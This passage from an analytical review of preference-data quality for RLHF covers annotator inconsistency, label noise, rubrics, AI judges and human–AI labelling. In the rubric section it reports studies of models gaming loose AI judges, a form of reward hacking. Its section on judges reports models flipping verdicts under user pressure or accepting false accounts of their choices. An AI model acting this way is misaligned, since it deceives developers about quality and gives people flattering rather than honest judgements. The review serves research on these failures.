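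Wu also swapped the labels on selected pairs. Swapping the 30% with the smallest reward margins, the close calls, nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while swapping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. In the smaller model, swapping the close calls changed the ranking of 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for the clear pairs. Wu attributes this to the reward model learning disproportionately from close calls. This is surprising, because a wrong label on a clear pair incurs a larger penalty and should change the scores more. The experiment does not isolate the cause.

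The finding is worrying because people are least likely to have a settled view on close calls. But Wu reversed every close call, whereas annotators who guessed would get about half of them right. Guessing would reverse about 15% of the whole dataset, with no consistent pattern. To do the damage seen in the experiment, annotators would have to choose the worse response nearly every time, as they might if they shared a habit that favoured it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effects of consistent bias in close calls than about the effects of guessing.

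To test whether a weakened reward model produces worse responses, Wu used *best-of-N* selection, in which a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. He generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, had each reward model pick from up to 64 of them, and scored its choice with the model trained on clean labels. Selection by a clean reward model raised the average score by 0.335. The gain shrank as he swapped more labels, and it was about zero with 50% swapped.

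A complete loss at 50% was inevitable, since those labels contain no information about quality. The decline at lower rates is more informative, but the judge was another reward model trained on the same dataset, so the experiment measures agreement with that model rather than with people. Wu acknowledges that best-of-N selection is also a simplified substitute for full reinforcement learning.

The highest score from every reward model, including the one trained on random labels, rose as there were more responses to choose from, because the maximum of a larger set of numbers tends to be higher. A rising reward during training is therefore not evidence that the responses are getting better.

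Statistical tests can detect the damage, but they require either a reward model known to be clean or several models trained on the same data. In practice, gross errors can go unnoticed for months. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. People found the bug only by reading the data, and correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

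### Whether less consistent harm ratings are too lenient

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent annotators from PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings, changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts and moves the average rating by more than 13 points out of 100.

Their appendix supports smaller figures. Li and colleagues drew five annotators at a time and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Removing the less consistent half of the annotators from the pool changed 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%), and removing the more consistent half instead changed 11 (7.3%). The 18.6% probably comes from adding the two, which gives 28 of 150, or 18.7%. But a developer can't remove both halves, so the sum doesn't describe any filter she could use.

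Some of the 17 changes may also be due to chance, because five people drawn from a random half of the annotators would sometimes reach a different verdict too. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how often that would happen. PluriHarms contains an unusually large share of borderline requests, so even a small shift in ratings can move many of them across the threshold of 50.

The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, and the less consistent annotators gave the lower ratings. If the halves are equal in size, removing one moves the overall average by only half the gap, or about 6.6 points.

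A bigger problem is what the researchers mean by inconsistency. They divided the annotators using their measure of variation within themes:

inconsistency ratio = variance within the theme / expected variance of a random batch of the same annotator's ratings

A low ratio is supposed to indicate stable preferences, but a careful annotator who distinguishes mild requests from severe ones can get a high ratio. Suppose two annotators rate five requests about self-harm, ranging from a question about warning signs to a request for methods. The first gives ratings of 5, 20, 45, 75 and 95, which have a variance of 1,116. The second gives 85, 90, 90, 95 and 90, which have a variance of 10. If random batches of each person's ratings have a variance of 1,000, their ratios are 1.1 and 0.01.

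The measure therefore classes the person who told the requests apart as inconsistent, and the person who reacted mainly to the subject as highly consistent. The second person's average rating is also much higher, at 90 against 48. This pattern could produce the reported link between consistency and severity (a correlation of −0.65 between the ratio and the average rating) even if both people would give the same ratings next month.

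The data can't show how much of the link comes from careful discrimination and how much from real instability. Subtracting each prompt's average rating before calculating the variances would remove some of the differences in severity, but asking annotators to rate some prompts again would be better. Until someone does this, a developer who filters on the ratio may be choosing stricter raters instead of more reliable ones, and a model trained on their ratings would probably refuse more requests.

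### Training on disputed comparisons

An older study, *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023), did compare reward models trained on different selections of data, although it selected the data by agreement between annotators. It used comparisons of short summaries of Reddit posts. All 22 votes went to the same summary in one pair, while the votes in another pair split 11 to 11.

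One experiment used four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a balanced range and one chosen at random. The reward model trained on the balanced range was the most accurate on new comparisons, and the one trained on the lowest agreement was clearly the worst.

They also checked the models' scores against experts' ratings of news summaries.

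| Training set | Correlation with coherence | Correlation with relevance | Correlation with factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Balanced range | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.29 |

Gooding and Mansoor suggest that comparisons everyone agrees on often involve an obvious flaw, so a model trained only on those may learn superficial signs of quality. The results for coherence and relevance fit this explanation, but the high-agreement model was the best at assessing whether a summary was factually consistent with its source. When they used the reward models to train a small summariser, the balanced set again gave the best results and the low-agreement set the worst, measured by overlap with reference summaries.

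The accuracy test slightly favoured the balanced and random sets, because the test comparisons were a random sample with a similar mix of easy and hard cases. The study also covers only one task and small training sets. Its results are still a reason not to keep only the comparisons that everyone finds easy. They don't show what would happen if a developer deleted the comparisons on which individual annotators changed their minds, since 22 people who split 11 to 11 on a pair may each have a firm preference.

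### Whether deleting answers that fail a retest helps

No published study appears to show that filtering by retest consistency improves a trained model. Ghafouri and colleagues call the effect of their filters on reward models an open question. The closest attempt is probably *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which found 68% retest agreement and therefore kept only strong preferences, 291 of 673. Its reward model was right on 72.8% of those 291. But the filter used how strongly people said they felt, not whether each answer stayed the same on retest, and the accuracy on the 291 doesn't show whether dropping the other 382 helped.

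Such a filter may help less than its appeal suggests. Suppose a developer can afford 10,000 judgements, and retest agreement is 68%. She could collect one judgement on each of 10,000 comparisons, or collect two on each of 5,000 and delete the 1,600 comparisons on which the answers differ. If each answer has an 80% chance of being correct, 94% of the remaining 3,400 comparisons will be labelled correctly. By the earlier formula for reversed labels, those 3,400 are equivalent to about 2,650 clean labels, while the 10,000 unfiltered judgements are equivalent to 3,600.

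The filtered data is worth 1/(2r) times as much as the unfiltered data, where r is retest agreement. The same formula holds if people change their answers because they choose at random when they have no preference. Since r is at least 50% in both cases, filtering never makes the data more valuable under these assumptions. It could still help if the unfiltered errors damage training in ways the formula leaves out, such as by strengthening the model's bias towards long answers.

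Deleting judgements that change when people are asked again also doesn't correct a lean towards one response, and can strengthen it. In the example with two equally good responses, 58 of every 100 judgements favour the longer one and 42 the brief one, a surplus of 16. Suppose the developer asks everyone again. People with a real preference repeat their answers, while those without one again choose the longer response 70% of the time, regardless of their first answer. About 17 judgements in 100 change. Half of these first favoured the longer response and half the brief one, so deleting them leaves the surplus at 16 but reduces the total to about 83. The longer response's share rises from 58% to 59.6%, and its odds after training rise from 25:1 to 49:1.

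A retest filters out a bias only if it changes whatever causes the bias. An annotator who always clicks left will contradict herself when the responses swap sides, so the filter will catch her. It will miss an annotator who always picks the longer response, because she will choose the same one after the swap.

An experiment could measure how much unstable judgements affect the trained model. Researchers would retest a whole dataset, then train one model on all the comparisons, a second on only those that got the same answer both times, and a third on a random selection of the same size. The third model would separate the effect of removing unstable judgements from the effect of having less data. New users who had supplied none of the training judgements would compare the models' replies. The researchers should also train a fourth model with extra comparisons, bought for the cost of the retest,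 to check whether filtering is a better use of the money.

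## Whether other training methods avoid the problem

A developer who distrusts a set of comparisons can train on something else, such as automatic checks, written principles, a rubric or another AI model's verdicts. These all still require human judgements, though different ones. Someone who no longer has to choose between two letters of condolence may instead have to decide how much weight a rubric should give to tact, and may have no settled view about that either.

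### Checking the answer automatically

With a verifiable reward, a program scores each response. If the answer to a maths problem is 42, a response that ends in 42 gets 1 and any other gets 0. For code, the program runs a set of tests. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that the method requires a truth to check responses against.

Training a model against an answer key or tests doesn't rely on anyone's preferences, so neither non-attitudes nor constructed preferences enter the reward. People still write the answer key and the tests, and they can get them wrong. If the tests for a name-sorting program include no accented letters, a model can pass them all and still put Émile after Zoe. But another programmer can show that this is a mistake, which isn't possible with a preference such as liking pale wallpaper.

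Where correctness can be checked directly, the check should work much better than human comparisons. In the small study of conversations described earlier, people's preferences matched a correctness score 72% of the time. If the other 28% were random errors about correctness, a developer would need about five human comparisons to learn as much as from one error-free comparison, according to the formula for reversed labels, 1/(1−2ε)². If people instead favoured the more confident explanation, extra comparisons wouldn't help.

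Exact matching fails when a correct answer can take several forms, such as "a half" and "0.5", but an AI model can compare the response with the known answer. For *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three students made 10,800 judgements of this kind, and their majority verdicts agreed strongly with the AI's. Such judgements are much easier than deciding which of two replies is better, because the judge already has the answer.

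Checking only the final answer doesn't assess the model's reasoning, so a solution with two errors that cancel out gets full marks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes one project that penalises spurious steps in mathematical reasoning and another in which combining verifiable and rubric rewards worked better than using either alone.

The bigger limit is that a program can check only some of the qualities that matter. It can confirm that a letter of condolence has fewer than 150 words and names the right person, but not that it comforts anyone. If a developer trains only on these checks, the model is rewarded for a short letter with the right name, whether or not the letter is comforting.

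### Principles that an AI applies

Anthropic researchers introduced *constitutional AI* in 2022. In the first stage, a model criticises its own replies using written principles, revises them, and trains on the revisions. In the second, a model chooses which of two replies better fits a principle. These choices train a reward model, as human annotators' choices would. The original version used AI judgements for harmlessness and kept human comparisons for helpfulness.

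Companies now publish longer documents about how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec.

Ghafouri and colleagues count constitutional AI among the methods their argument covers. Constitutional AI moves the human judgement from replies to principles, and people may find it easy to endorse a principle they have never thought through. Suppose 95 people in 100 agree that an assistant should respect the user's autonomy. They then read a reply that helps a man stop taking his heart tablets because he asked for help, and half of them object. They would probably endorse the principle again in a retest next month, but the developer can't learn from their endorsement what the model should do about the tablets.

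An unformed view can also do more damage in a principle than in a comparison. Suppose 10,000 comparisons depend on whether a reply should be frank or gentle, and the annotators have no view and choose at random. The reward margin between frank and gentle replies will stay near zero. But if whoever writes the principles has no view either and happens to write "prefer frankness", the AI will pick the frank reply almost every time, and training will produce a frank model.

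Anyone can read a written principle and ask why it is there. The developer can change it and have the AI relabel the comparisons, which costs far less than hiring annotators to label another 10,000. Principles therefore suit cases where an organisation has already decided on a policy and mainly wants a model to apply it consistently. For example, a company that has decided not to help people forge adoption papers gains nothing by asking annotators whether they like the refusal.

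Public consultation can show where a company's principles differ from other people's views. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with its Model Spec. Respondents largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI changed it in response to some of the disagreements. General agreement suggests that a principle points in the right direction, but it is weaker evidence of how to apply the principle when it conflicts with another. Klingefjord and colleagues' moral graph ties each value to a kind of situation, and *OpenAI x DFT*, an early report on the project, presents the graph as a step beyond constitutional AI.

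### Splitting one verdict into a checklist

A rubric gets closer to particular cases, because it can list different criteria for each prompt. During training, an AI judge reads a response and decides whether it meets each criterion. The reward is then

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and those about avoiding a pitfall 0.9. A verifiable reward is the special case in which the only criterion is a correct answer.

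Suppose someone asks how much paracetamol an adult can safely take in a day. The essential criterion is giving the correct maximum dose, and the important one is warning that cold remedies may contain the same drug. Using plain language is optional, and the pitfall is advising the person to take more if the pain continues. A reply that only gives the dose and avoids the pitfall scores 1.9 / 2.9, or 0.66. A reply that leaves out the dose but meets the other three criteria gets the same score.

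Most people would want the reply to include the dose. They could probably answer each of the four questions consistently, but the tie comes from the weights, which somebody had to choose. A weighted sum may also be the wrong formula. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) cites interviews about kidney allocation in which 10 of 20 people used cut-offs or other rules that no weighted sum can reproduce. Someone who treated the dose as a cut-off would reject any reply without it, however clearly written.

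Kitch and Shah also studied reviewers at a machine-learning conference, who scored each paper on the same three criteria but differed in how much each criterion counted toward their overall rating. Using a simplified model, they estimate that nearly 16% of decisions would change if all reviewers combined the criteria as the reviewing community does. They treat departures from the community's formula as bias, although a reviewer who cares more about originality than her colleagues do may hold that view firmly.

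Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the AI judge the whole rubric and asking for one score out of ten, which worked best overall. This method avoids fixed weights by letting the judge decide how to combine the criteria, but it again relies on a single overall verdict.

They measured the results on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a test in which doctors' rubrics determine the score.

| How the model was trained | HealthBench score |
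|---|---|
| Imitating experts' answers | 20.4% |
| AI score out of ten | 23.9% |
| AI score out of ten, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubrics, based on reference answers | 35.9% |

Rubrics and reference answers each added about 8 points to a plain AI score, and together they added 12. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpassed scoring with a reference answer, but its lead was only 0.3 points on 1,000 prompts, which could easily be due to chance. AI-written rubrics did about as well as human ones when the AI saw a good answer first, so the most useful human contribution may be the answer rather than the rubric.

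In a separate experiment with a larger set of medical prompts, training on rubrics raised the HealthBench score by up to 31% relative to training on plain AI scores. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was up to 7%. None of these methods used human comparisons, so the results don't show that rubrics work better than human comparisons. HealthBench favours models trained on rubrics, because it scores answers in much the same way. GPQA avoids that problem, but the gain there was much smaller.

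### How models learn to satisfy a rubric

A model can learn to satisfy the judge without satisfying the rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. Three leading models from different companies, none of them used in the training, checked the judges' decisions.

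Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that all three checkers rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it was 15–21% on medical questions and 19–28% on science questions, with no upward trend. The true rates are probably higher, because a criterion counted only if all three checkers rejected it.

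The judges made three kinds of mistakes, in roughly equal numbers. They gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, when it implied something without stating it, or when it mentioned the right topic without making the required point. For example, a judge might accept "be careful with other medicines" as the warning about cold remedies.

Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to train their models and to grade the HealthBench answers, so part of their gain, though probably not all of it, may come from learning what that judge scores highly. Mahmoud and colleagues trained their own medical model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and its HealthBench score rose until step 200. By step 450 the model had lost a quarter of that gain, while the model trained with the stronger judge was still improving.

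A better judge can't make up for an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three checkers to compare the original Qwen model with the medical model trained using the stronger judge. The checkers preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 overall.

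This is probably because it is easier to list what a good answer contains than every way it could go wrong. Criteria that reward the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight in these rubrics, while criteria that required the judge to check a fact, or that ruled something out, carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of fact-checking and exclusion criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues say that this correlation doesn't prove the cause.

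The judgments made without a rubric also came from AI models. Some readers might accept a longer answer if it were more complete, but few would accept a less factually accurate one. The result weakens the argument based on HealthBench scores, because a model can score higher on a rubric while giving worse answers.

Researchers have proposed several remedies for gaming. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the model can't adapt to one fixed list, and measures gaming by comparing the training judge's marks with a stronger judge's. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal for when to stop training. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured the probability it assigned to the same answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure peaked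 within 100 steps of the peak in the checkers' scores. None of these remedies helps a developer find out whether people care about the criteria.

### Criteria written by the public

In *CoVal*, OpenAI researchers Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people from 19 countries directly how an AI should respond to contested requests, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. For each request, participants ranked four replies, then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria.

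When people have to write an answer, researchers can spot unusable ones that a comparison would hide. The researchers removed entries such as "Yes", "+1" and "I like this", along with contradictions such as "be neutral and take a position on one side". Some of these people may have had nothing in mind, and others may have misread the task. If they had only clicked on a reply, their answers would have looked like everyone else's. Rating ready-made criteria has the same problem, because someone without a view can move a rating to 7 as easily as she can pick the reply on the left.

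After cleaning, 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria remained. The full version of the dataset includes all the criteria, about 15 per request, even when they conflict. A core version includes up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per request.

In the full version, a criterion's contribution to a reply's score is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that a single person wrote and rated at 10 therefore counts for 10, nearly as much as one that 16 people rated at 6 on average, which counts for 12. Hitzig and colleagues say that other formulas would be reasonable.

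Choosing the core criteria also takes judgement. One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Participants favoured both limiting the reply to economics and discussing gender equality, but the core version keeps only the criterion on gender equality. A language model proposed such choices and people reviewed them, so the final rubric depends partly on views that no participant expressed.

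To test the scores, 982 people, some of them new, ranked three replies to each of a sample of requests. In any pair of replies, people preferred the one with the higher score a little over 60% of the time. When the researchers averaged everyone's rankings first, the scores predicted the order of about 75% of pairs. Averaging would produce that improvement whether people disagreed because their settled tastes differed or because some of them were guessing. The researchers report no retest of the criteria ratings, so it is unclear whether someone who rated a criterion 7 would do so again.

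Mahmoud and colleagues give an example of the marking errors they found. A parent asks for help telling a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. One core criterion requires the reply to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones, while another requires it to avoid personal opinions. A GPT-5 reply got full marks on both, although it never made the affirmation and only advised the parent to explain what "we believe" and to respect others.

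Hitzig and colleagues used the rubrics to score replies and did not train a model on them. They warn that a model trained to raise the score might satisfy the criteria only superficially, and that an answer would have to be too long to get a full score on the longer rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest that this warning is justified. A developer with unstable comparisons would probably find these rubrics more useful at first for learning what annotators were weighing than as a reward.

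### Judges that give the same answer every time

The simplest replacement for an annotator is an AI model that compares two replies without a rubric. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces instructions for such a model from MT-Bench, an influential early test of chatbots. The model must ignore the order and length of the replies, explain its comparison, and then choose A, B or a tie.

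Developers can set such a judge to give its most probable answer every time, so it almost always gives the same verdict on the same text. Its retest agreement will then be close to 100%, but a judge that always picks the longer reply would also score close to 100%.

Comparing a judge with people gives a better idea of its validity. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 as a judge of recommendations for improving the design of software. The paper measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. GPT-5.4's kappa with the majority of human votes was 0.40. It was too generous, giving a positive verdict in 43% of the cases where people gave a negative one. Adding a sentence to its instructions to encourage it to be conservative raised the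 kappa to 0.48. The newer GPT-5.5 reached 0.59.

Human experts' agreement with one another averaged 0.72, which the researchers treat as the highest score a judge could expect. This slightly favors the AI, because they compared it with a majority vote, and a majority is usually easier to agree with than one expert. The extra sentence also shows that an AI judge's verdicts can depend on the wording of its instructions, which a developer won't notice without varying them.

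*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives a formal test for whether an AI can replace annotators. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the AI matches the remaining annotators at least as well as the missing one did. This is a sensible minimum, but an AI that shares the annotators' habits will pass. For example, if the annotators all choose long replies because they are in a hurry, an AI that also chooses long replies will match them.

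### Telling a judge that it chose the other reply

Wu repeated his experiment with swapped choices on fifteen AI models. Each model compared 200 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF and explained its choices. In the next message, Wu congratulated the model on preferring the reply it had rejected and asked what made that reply stronger.

Nine of the fifteen accepted this false account at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 corrected the mistake 99 times out of 100. The one time it didn't, it had called a reply "unhelpful and repetitive", then praised the same reply for being clear and focused.

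Wu then had the models answer with a letter, A or B, and no explanation. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen. In DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, even though the model's original letter was still in the conversation. Wu concludes that detection relies on shallow matching with earlier text. This fits a few models, but six of the fifteen remained almost perfect without their explanations, and one improved.

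Social pressure had a much stronger effect. In this version, the message described the model's choice correctly, but the user said the other reply was much better and asked the model to reconsider. The thirteen models tested in a clean version changed their verdicts at a median rate of 91.4%, although most of them could identify their original choice.

Wu also reports that models were more likely to accept a false account when their first preference was weak. But he called a preference weak if it disagreed with the human label, and did not measure how strongly the model held it. In those cases, the false account pushed the model towards the reply that people had preferred, so some of the models may have been correcting a mistake.

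In ordinary labelling, a judge gives one verdict in a fresh conversation and nobody argues with it, so neither failure would usually affect the data. The experiment matters more for a developer who wants to check a verdict by asking the judge whether it is sure. A hint of disapproval would change the verdict of most of these models. None of the fifteen was a flagship model of 2026, and newer ones may change their verdicts less easily. A judge that never changes its verdict could still be consistently wrong.

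### Dividing the work between people and AI

If AI judges are good at easy comparisons, developers can save people for the rest. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, do this in rounds:

1. An AI model labels every comparison, and the researchers train a reward model on its labels.
2. They sort the comparisons by reward margin. A large margin in favour of the chosen reply suggests that the AI's label is right. A small or negative margin suggests a hard case or a mistake.
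3. People label some of the doubtful comparisons. Where the reward model strongly contradicts the AI's label, the researchers simply reverse it.
4. They train a new reward model on the human labels and the most trustworthy AI labels, then repeat the process.

With GPT-4o as the first judge, the method raised accuracy on HH-RLHF from 74.7% to 89.6%, with people labelling only 6% of the comparisons. On a dataset of summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with people labelling 7%. The researchers gave the human labels extra weight by repeating them in the training data. In one test on HH-RLHF without this repetition or a filter on doubtful AI labels, five rounds of human labelling raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.8%.

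The 89.6% is surprisingly high. HH-RLHF's 63% agreement rate implies that a quarter of its labels are wrong, if the errors are random. Someone who knew every annotator's real preference would then match only 75% of the labels, about as many as GPT-4o did at the start. A match of 90% must mean either that the labels in this test had far fewer errors than usual, or that the reward model learnt to predict annotators' habits as well as their preferences.

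Xu and colleagues also trained language models on the resulting labels. On HH-RLHF, the model trained on the mixed labels beat a reference model 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for one trained entirely on human labels and 49.2% for one trained on GPT-4o's. The researchers suggest that their method filtered out noise in the human data. That is plausible, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the comparisons, and an AI judge may rate models trained on another AI's labels more highly than people would.

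This kind of routing sends people the comparisons that an AI finds hardest, which are often the ones people are least likely to have a settled view on. It then treats their answers as the truth. If an annotator guesses, repeating her label four times gives her guess the weight of four confident answers.

Other projects choose the share of human labels differently. Miranda and colleagues predict how well a reward model would perform with various mixtures of human and AI labels, then use the most promising mixture. According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), they tested the reward models directly and with best-of-N selection, but left open whether the benefit carries over to full preference training. The method in *Who Should We Listen to More?* assigns limited human labeling to the comparisons expected to most improve how well the data represents different kinds of user.

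*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) guides AI judges by giving them up to eight human-verified comparisons similar to the one they are labelling. The judges also get notes on each new comparison, including how objective and how controversial it is. Skywork uses these notes for labelling, but they could also help a developer spot comparisons on which annotators may have no settled view.

*CropReward* (2026), a paper on cropping photographs, leaves every final label to people. It uses agreement among five AI judges to set how many people look at each pair of crops. The people don't see the AI's votes, and if they disagree with each other, another person votes. This puts more human effort into close calls without letting the AI influence the answers. But if two crops are equally attractive, the developer pays for an extra vote that still produces a winner.

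Developers can also vary what they ask people. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou et al., 2026) works out how to divide a fixed budget between finding correct answers and collecting comparisons of AI-generated ones. Even if a pharmacist charges ten times as much to state the right dose as an ordinary annotator does to choose between two replies, it may be worth paying her for some of the questions. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu et al., 2025) describes a method that involves no people at this stage. It uses a fast reward model for clear cases and an expensive AI judge for uncertain ones, which worked better than calling the judge at random for the same cost.

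All these systems decide who should answer without accounting for whether the person has a preference to report. A router that accounted for this would need more than two options, because some comparisons call for a narrower question and others should have no label.

### What happens to each kind of unformed preference

The methods differ most in where an unformed judgement ends up.

| Method | Non-attitudes | Constructed preferences | Measurement artefacts |
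|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable rewards | Removes them from whatever the check covers | Removes them from whatever the check covers | Removes clicking habits, but a faulty test creates a new artefact |
| Written principles | Moves them to the people who write or approve the principles | Moves them to the choice and wording of the principles | Removes clicking habits, but keeps the ambiguity of words such as "harmful" |
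| Rubrics | Exposes some if people write the criteria, but keeps them in ratings of ready-made ones | Settles some with narrower questions, and moves the rest to the weights | Reduces ambiguity, but lets the model exploit loose marking |
| AI judge without a rubric | Hides them behind a steady answer | Moves them to the judge's instructions and training | Replaces people's habits with the judge's |
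| Routing | Keeps them, and may concentrate them in the human share | Keeps them, and may concentrate them in the human share | Depends on who labels each comparison |

Only verifiable rewards avoid the problem of unformed preferences altogether, because they are limited to questions whose answers don't depend on preference. Rubrics are the most promising alternative for questions that mix facts with taste, as long as they penalise errors as well as reward content. Training on written principles is suitable for rules that an organisation is prepared to defend.

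An AI judge without a rubric can hide disagreement that human raters would reveal. If ten people split evenly over whether a grieving widow would rather have practical advice or sympathy, the developer learns that the question is unsettled. But if an AI judge picks sympathy all ten times, the label looks settled and the developer has no reason to look further.

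## How to test a dataset and choose a method

When ten annotators disagree about a reply to a widow, a developer needs to know why before training on their answers. The reason is hard to find once the answers have been collected, because most of the useful tests depend on items that the team adds before annotators start.

### Sorting the items first

A team should first remove everything that a program can check, such as sums and code with tests, and then remove the questions for which people's preferences are the wrong standard. For example, a pharmacist should supply the safe dose of a drug, and a written policy should determine whether an assistant helps one person deceive another. Retesting raters won't catch these cases, because people can consistently prefer flattery.

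The team can sort the remaining data by type of task, because an overall average can hide large differences between types. If annotators give the same answer to a repeated comparison 90% of the time for explanations and 50% of the time for moral advice, equal numbers of each give an overall figure of 70%, which describes neither type. But each type needs its own tests, so 500 repeats are enough to measure three types fairly well, while ten types would get 50 repeats each and a margin of error of about 13 points.

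Ghafouri and colleagues suggest leaving greetings and other generic exchanges out of preference data, or asking only whether a reply is acceptable. The evidence about greetings is weak, but the suggestion is sensible because a fine-grained ranking of greetings is of little use for training a model.

### Tests to build into the work

The basic test is to show an annotator the same comparison again later, without marking it as a repeat, and count how often her answer stays the same. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* reversed the order of the responses on its repeats to check for consistency over time and position bias together, but a changed answer could then come from either the delay or the new position. A team can separate the two by swapping the order on only half of the repeats. If answers stay the same 88% of the time in the original order and 70% of the time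 after a swap, position on the screen probably explains the gap. The same study also included pairs of identical responses, which in a preference task would catch annotators who call one reply "much better" without reading them.

Framing pairs need more care. Ghafouri and colleagues reject the pair "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" because the second question adds a criterion. They accept "Rate the harmfulness of this prompt" and "How dangerous is this prompt?", which is debatable, since an insult can be harmful without being dangerous. The wording of the instructions can matter as much as the wording of the items. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites earlier work in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement between annotators from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.72, even though the annotators confirmed that the task was the same.

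The result of a framing test means little unless you also measure how often people give the same answer when an identical question is repeated. Suppose people give the same answer to a reworded question 70% of the time. The wording is a serious problem if they give the same answer to an identical question 90% of the time, but not if that figure is also 70%.

Asking an annotator several questions about the same value can show whether she has a general preference. Suppose six pairs of replies differ mainly in length. An annotator who guesses has only about a 3% chance of favouring the same length in all six. Mixed answers are harder to interpret, because she may firmly prefer short recipes and long explanations of tax.

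Annotators also need a way to say that they are unsure. Cobb and Nance (2011), in *The Consequences of Measuring Non-Attitudes about Foreign Trade Preferences*, asked 663 adults in North Carolina about trade agreements such as NAFTA. When offered a "neutral" answer, 51% chose it, and slightly more of the rest opposed the agreements than supported them. When the researchers pressed the neutral group to take a side, a majority of the whole sample supported the agreements. The two sides had been so close that a modest lean towards support in the neutral group could have caused the reversal. An interface that forces a choice would have recorded only the final majority.

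Cobb and Nance note a dispute about whether a "no opinion" option also discards real opinions. Their two-step question avoids much of this problem because it records the neutral answer first, then which way the respondent leans, and the researcher keeps both. A team could do the same with separate buttons for "can't judge" and "equally good". Ghafouri and colleagues recommend tracking how often annotators use such options and not penalising them for it.

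None of these tests shows how annotators interpret a criterion, such as whether half of them take "helpful" to mean "comforting", so someone has to ask them what they think it means. Interviews don't need a large sample. If one annotator in five reads the criterion differently, ten randomly chosen interviewees will include at least one such annotator 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If only one in twenty does, the chance is 40% with ten interviews and 64% with twenty.

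### Three levels of effort

Ghafouri and colleagues group the tests into three tiers.

| Tier | What the team adds | Spacing | Extra cost | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lightweight | Repeats of 5–8% of each annotator's items | A different session if possible, and at least 20 items in between | 5–10% | Severe non-attitudes and unreliable annotators |
| 2. Targeted | Repeats of 5% of items, framing pairs for 10–15%, and several items on one value | As in tier 1, with a delay if one person sees both wordings | 15–25% | Also constructed preferences and items that are sensitive to wording |
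| 3. Research | Repeats of 20–30% of items, both wordings of 10–15%, random order, comparisons between groups, and 10–20 interviews | One to two weeks for repeats, and days between wordings | 50% or more | Also order effects and different readings of the criteria |

Tier 1 is cheap. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a $5,000 budget for 10,000 judgements. But Tier 1 can't distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, because both lead to changed answers.

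Their table puts the extra cost of tier 2 at 15–25%, but their worked costing comes to only 7–10%. That costing allows two to four hours of skilled work to write 1,000 framing pairs, or 7 to 14 seconds per pair. If writing and checking a pair takes three minutes, 1,000 pairs take 50 hours, which at $30 an hour adds $1,500 to the same $5,000 budget. A few hundred pairs would cost less and still give a reasonable overall estimate.

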